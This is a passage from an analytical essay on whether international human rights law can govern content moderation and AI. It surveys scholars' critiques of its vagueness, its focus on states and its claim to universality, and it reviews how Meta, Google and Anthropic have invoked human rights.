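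Irene Khan, Kaye's successor as Special Rapporteur, took a different approach to platform power in her final report of June 2026. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Cinemata named in UN Special Rapporteur's final report on freedom of expression*, she presented the social network Mastodon, the data rights group MyData Global and Cinemata, a civic media platform in the Asia-Pacific, as models of democratic design. Kaye has mostly asked how to make the dominant platforms behave better, while Khan's examples suggest building alternatives to them.

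Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, came closer to Kaye on self-regulation, calling it "nowhere near sufficient" in a letter of September 2026. But he was also concerned about existential risk from AI, which Kaye has tended to treat as a distraction. In 2018 Kaye described artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) as still distant. In 2024 he praised the Advisory Body for focusing on present harms when so much of the debate was about "science-fiction, civilization-ending tools".

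His complaint made sense as a warning against ignoring people whom AI was already harming, but it is less convincing now as a judgement about which risks deserve attention. His legal argument doesn't depend on it. The Covenant also protects the right to life, and a government that takes this right seriously has reason to guard against catastrophic harm as well as biased comment filters.

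## Is human rights law too vague or too centred on states to govern AI?

Most of the serious criticism of Kaye's proposal concerns content moderation, where companies have tried it. Some of that criticism applies to AI with little change, but some hardly applies.

### Vagueness

Douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, asks why companies obsessed with growth agreed so quickly to follow rules that should restrain them. She suspects that they agreed largely because the law would barely restrain them, though they may also care about human rights. Her test is whether a platform's lawyer, after consulting human rights law, would feel compelled to adopt a policy that the company wouldn't have adopted anyway. Facebook should know without a treaty that incitement to genocide is wrong. In harder cases, she argues, the law allows several answers, so the company can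 choose the one it likes and present it as following human rights law.

One of Douek's examples is Holocaust denial. Facebook refused for years to remove it, and the legal scholar Evelyn Aswad thought human rights law could have given the company the justification it was struggling to find. But the UN Human Rights Committee has taken conflicting positions. In 1996 it found that France had not violated Article 19 by convicting an academic who denied the Holocaust. In 2011 it wrote that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. A lawyer could treat the later statement as the current rule, and Douek accepts that this reading might not be hard to defend.

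However, that rule is about states punishing people. Facebook can't convict anyone, so the reasons for stopping a government from imposing an official history may not apply to the company. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights accepted a German politician's conviction for Holocaust denial, but Germany is still bound by the Covenant. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should obey local law, so a platform has to decide whether the German ban is a legitimate local law or the kind of censorship it should resist. Facebook and Twitter both banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, after long public pressure on Facebook in particular. Douek doesn't think the law clearly settles whether they were right.

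The three-part test still helps a little, because it pushes the company to consider labelling or demoting the posts before deleting them. But the company couldn't work out from the test whether a label was enough.

Kaye answered the charge of vagueness in a 2019 essay that Douek quotes, writing that companies have "ample jurisprudence to draw from", including the judgments of regional courts in Europe, the Americas and Africa. They do, but the regional systems sometimes disagree. The EU's Court of Justice has held that European law may require some automated filtering, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids censorship before publication. A company that consulted more case law, as Kaye advises, would find support for both positions. Kaye does allow for some variation. In his 2019 UN report on online hate, he asked companies whose rules differ from international standards to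 explain the difference in advance.

Susan Benesch, who runs a research group on speech that leads to violence, replies more practically by doing the missing interpretation. Benesch (2020), in *But Facebook's Not a Country*, starts from the requirement that a limit on speech must rest on law. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that a "norm" can count as law, so a platform's rules can qualify if they are public and precise. She concludes that companies would have to publish their rules in far more detail, much as they appear in moderators' manuals. For example, the company publicly banned hate speech against groups such as women and Black people, but the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's internal rules made an exception for "subsets" of those groups, such as female drivers. A secret exception fails Benesch's version of the test, so here the law does give a definite answer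 that the company hadn't reached by itself.

Article 20, on incitement, is harder to adapt. UN guidance called the Rabat Plan of Action defines incitement as statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence. Benesch thinks imminence is a poor standard for platforms, because by the time mass violence is imminent it is usually too late to prevent it. She would change the standard, so she is partly writing new rules. She also warns that applying the law without more work of this kind could make moderation more confused.

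Di Stefano (2024), in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, sees nothing unusual about this vagueness, because international law always develops through interpretation. Interpreters have already lowered the threshold for what counts as inhuman treatment and extended the protection of LGBT people. This is a good answer to the claim that the law can never become clear. But it doesn't help much with Douek's more immediate problem, that platforms make billions of decisions and do most of the interpreting themselves while the case law develops.

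The problem is probably worse for AI systems that produce speech. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an essay denying the Holocaust and it refuses. The company hasn't removed anything the user said. The user could claim a right to seek information, and the company could reply that it is only deciding what its own product writes. A lawyer would find even less guidance on this than on deleted posts.

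Human rights law is more helpful on discrimination. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, notes that one computer scientist counted at least 21 definitions of fairness. Courts and campaigners have argued about the meaning of equality for decades, so she thinks human rights law at least narrows the definitions to an intelligible range. That would help in a case like DeepText, where an ethics code that only promises fairness is too vague to settle the matter.

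Kate Jones (2023) makes the same comparison more forcefully in *AI governance and human rights*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House. She treats "human rights are vague" as one of nine myths. She replies that human rights law has an established method for weighing competing interests, and that courts have already adapted it to new technology. For example, the European Court of Human Rights devised new tests for the bulk interception of online communications. She contrasts this with ethics, a branch of philosophy with many versions.

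Her example of facial recognition, though, shows that the law still leaves much room for disagreement. Many civil society groups say the technology violates human rights law. Jones thinks the law permits it for good reasons of safety or security, provided the system is properly configured and constrained. Both sides are applying the same law, and a police force deciding whether to buy the cameras would still need more specific rules.

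### A law written for states

The Covenant binds states, and some of its terms make little sense for a company. Benesch points out that a private company has no national security to protect, so it shouldn't restrict speech on that ground. Douek adds that platforms aren't especially qualified to judge public health or the morals of users around the world.

Kaye accepts part of this objection. In his 2019 report on online hate, he wrote that companies can't assess threats to national security or public order as governments can, and that restrictions on those grounds should follow a legal order from a state. Benesch, by contrast, would let companies act on public order grounds to prevent mass violence. This limit on what companies can assess often matters less for AI. A company that stops its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent can justify the restriction as protecting other people's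 lives, without assessing national security.

Brenda Dvoskin raises a deeper objection concerning the UN Guiding Principles. In *Expert Governance of Online Speech* (2023), she recalls that a 2003 UN draft would have given companies the same general human rights obligations as states. It failed after business and several governments opposed it. John Ruggie, who then wrote the Guiding Principles, deliberately separated states' duties from companies' responsibilities. Companies were to read the treaties as a list of people's rights and avoid infringing those rights.

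Dvoskin's example is Nike, whose suppliers' abuses included child labour. Children already had a right not to do that work, so Nike's responsibility was to find the abuse and stop contributing to it. But international law doesn't recognise a right to post on a private platform against its owner's editorial policy, so Dvoskin asks which right a platform infringes when it deletes a lawful post. She adds that if every company had to apply Article 19 to the speech it hosts, newspapers would have to as well.

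Di Stefano replies that companies can't respect rights without consulting the treaties and their authoritative interpretations, and that nothing prevents them from applying what they find. That is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the missing right, so Dvoskin has the stronger argument on content moderation.

Her objection is much weaker for many uses of AI. Hiring software that rejects women is more like the Nike case than like a deleted post, because states must already prohibit discrimination and no new right is needed. In this respect, Kaye's argument works better for AI than for the platforms he first applied it to.

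Douek notes that the First Amendment protects corporate speech, while international human rights law does not. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what to include in its main feeds. A law forcing platforms to carry everything Article 19 protects would probably fail in American courts. Kaye had already called it an "open question" in 2016 how to reconcile users' expression with companies' freedom to design their platforms.

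Jones answers the objection that human rights are only about governments by pointing to states' duty to protect people from companies, and to the Guiding Principles. She also mentions laws that make human rights due diligence compulsory, including one the European Commission had then proposed for larger companies, which she expected to be "transformative". The EU adopted that law in 2024, but in December 2025 its institutions agreed to delay it and limit it to far fewer companies.

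This shows how much the reply depends on legislation. Like the duty to protect, compulsory due diligence affects companies only through laws, which lawmakers can later weaken.

Su gives two examples of how this affects people. Arkansas introduced an algorithm that drastically cut nursing care for severely disabled people, leaving some alone for hours without food or medicine. A domestic court ordered the state government to stop using it. But Su sees no clear legal remedy, beyond mobilising public opinion, for Uighurs in Xinjiang whom the Chinese authorities monitor with facial recognition.

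Even where courts work well, the limits of a private developer's responsibility are unsettled, as *Clarifying Human Rights Standards through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* notes. The philosopher Mathias Risse is more pessimistic, arguing in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that none of the three major regulatory regimes for AI genuinely serves human rights. He argues that success requires, among other things, the practical ability to enforce rules against the main developers.

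### Whose law is it?

Kaye's claim that human rights law is universal is weakest in the two countries with the most powerful AI industries. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, but with five reservations (one of them on speech), five understandings and four declarations, which Benesch calls a "wall of fine print". China had not ratified it when Dvoskin completed her article in August 2022.

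Both countries did endorse the Guiding Principles. Dvoskin thinks governments could endorse them partly because Ruggie hadn't turned the treaties into rules for companies. If so, Kaye can't easily use that endorsement as evidence that governments want companies to apply the Covenant.

Jones replies that every state is party to at least some human rights treaties, and that every UN member takes part in reviews of its record. No set of AI ethics principles has comparable support. Governments are also still making new commitments. In 2025, 21 countries backed a joint statement calling for AI governance rooted in international human rights law, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance efforts centre on human rights* (2025). These countries are a small share of the world's governments, but they include Ghana as well as several European states.

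Su thinks competition between countries makes a common framework more necessary. She describes "AI nationalism", in which governments promote their own AI companies for strategic reasons and have less incentive to agree on shared rules. Companies can then exploit the gaps between national laws. Human rights law gives governments a starting point for shared rules, and Su notes that even China's first national statement on AI ethics mentioned human rights. But given what she reports about Xinjiang, that mention is weak evidence that the shared vocabulary changes what governments do.

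Dvoskin's main concern is who gets to interpret the law. In April 2021 Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, considered a video of two adults in blackface playing Black Pete, a character from Dutch folklore. Facebook had deleted the video under its ban on blackface caricatures. The Board said human rights law would not let a state impose such a general ban, but Facebook had met its human rights responsibilities by adopting one. It relied on experts' reports to show that blackface causes objective harm as well as offence.

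Dvoskin objects that the Board presented a political choice as an application of universal rules, though she doesn't argue that Facebook should have kept the video. If human rights law already contains the public's answer, experts have less reason to ask the public. She also notices that supporters of human rights law can avoid criticism by changing position. They cite the case law when critics call the law vague, but say companies needn't follow it exactly when critics object that it doesn't suit companies.

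Kaye wants the public involved, and Dvoskin acknowledges his attention to civil society in the Global South, but she objects that participation only refines the details. Her objection also applies to AI, because an outside auditor who decides how much bias is acceptable is making a political choice. But ethics boards have the same problem. The Oversight Board at least published its reasoning, which allowed Dvoskin to criticise it.

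In *A Third-World Critique of the Human Rights-Based Approach to Content Moderation*, the legal scholar Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew (2024) argues that the approach concentrates on individuals and neglects the communal rights and duties in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. He draws on Third World scholarship on international law, which examines the field's colonial origins and its treatment of poorer countries. He points out that Meta's human rights policy lists UN and International Labour Organization texts but no African ones. Platforms also moderate badly in most African languages, and their rules are often unavailable in those languages.

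Ayalew wants a broader human rights law, so Kaye could accept much of this. Kaye lists African courts among the sources of useful case law, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights expects platforms to build human rights into their processes. Su adds that ethics codes are hardly more inclusive, citing a study of AI guidelines in which African and Latin American countries were not represented. The communal duties are harder to accommodate because a government could use them to silence a critic in the community's name, though a moderator might also use them to protect a minority from hatred.

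### What companies have done with it

Kaye hoped that human rights commitments would help companies resist governments, and there is some evidence that they do. In August 2020 Facebook cited human rights law when it said it would challenge a Thai order to block a million-member group critical of the king, though it still blocked the group in Thailand.

Meta, then called Facebook, adopted a human rights policy in March 2021 that committed it to respect human rights as set out in the Guiding Principles. Douek found that four human rights assessments the company had commissioned earlier for developing countries were, even combined, shorter and shallower than its civil rights audit for the United States. The company set no timetable for acting on the four assessments.

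The policy faced a harder test in January 2025, when Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Some of the new rules may have protected more lawful speech, so the changes didn't necessarily breach Article 19. Meta failed more clearly in how it made them. In April the Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily, without saying publicly what human rights due diligence it had done, if any. The Board could recommend that Meta assess the effects, but it couldn't reverse the changes.

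Voluntary bodies outside the companies have failed too. Douek notes that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left the Global Network Initiative in 2013, years before Kaye chaired it. Edward Snowden's leaks had shown that the initiative's checks missed how much data many members shared with the US government.

Su fears that AI companies will co-opt human rights law in a similar way, by treating a completed assessment as proof of good conduct. She cites the Canadian mining company Nevsun, which had a human rights policy based on the Guiding Principles. In 2015 an outside auditor called the risk of child labour at its mine in Eritrea "remote". Five years later, Canada's Supreme Court allowed Eritrean workers who alleged torture to sue the company. The lawsuit shows how little a reassuring assessment can reveal about other abuses, though it doesn't prove the auditor wrong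 about child labour. Su concludes that regulation by checklist may sometimes be as weak as a company's own ethics code.

AI companies do refer to human rights. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had drawn on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for some of the principles it used to train its Claude models. Training on these principles may affect how a model answers, but it doesn't give an injured person a remedy. At a June 2025 panel summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025), Google's representative said its AI principles build on its commitment to the Guiding Principles.

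Four months before that panel, Google had deleted from those principles a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights. Google kept a general reference to human rights and international law, but it could remove the specific promises whenever it liked, which is the weakness Kaye identifies in ethics codes.
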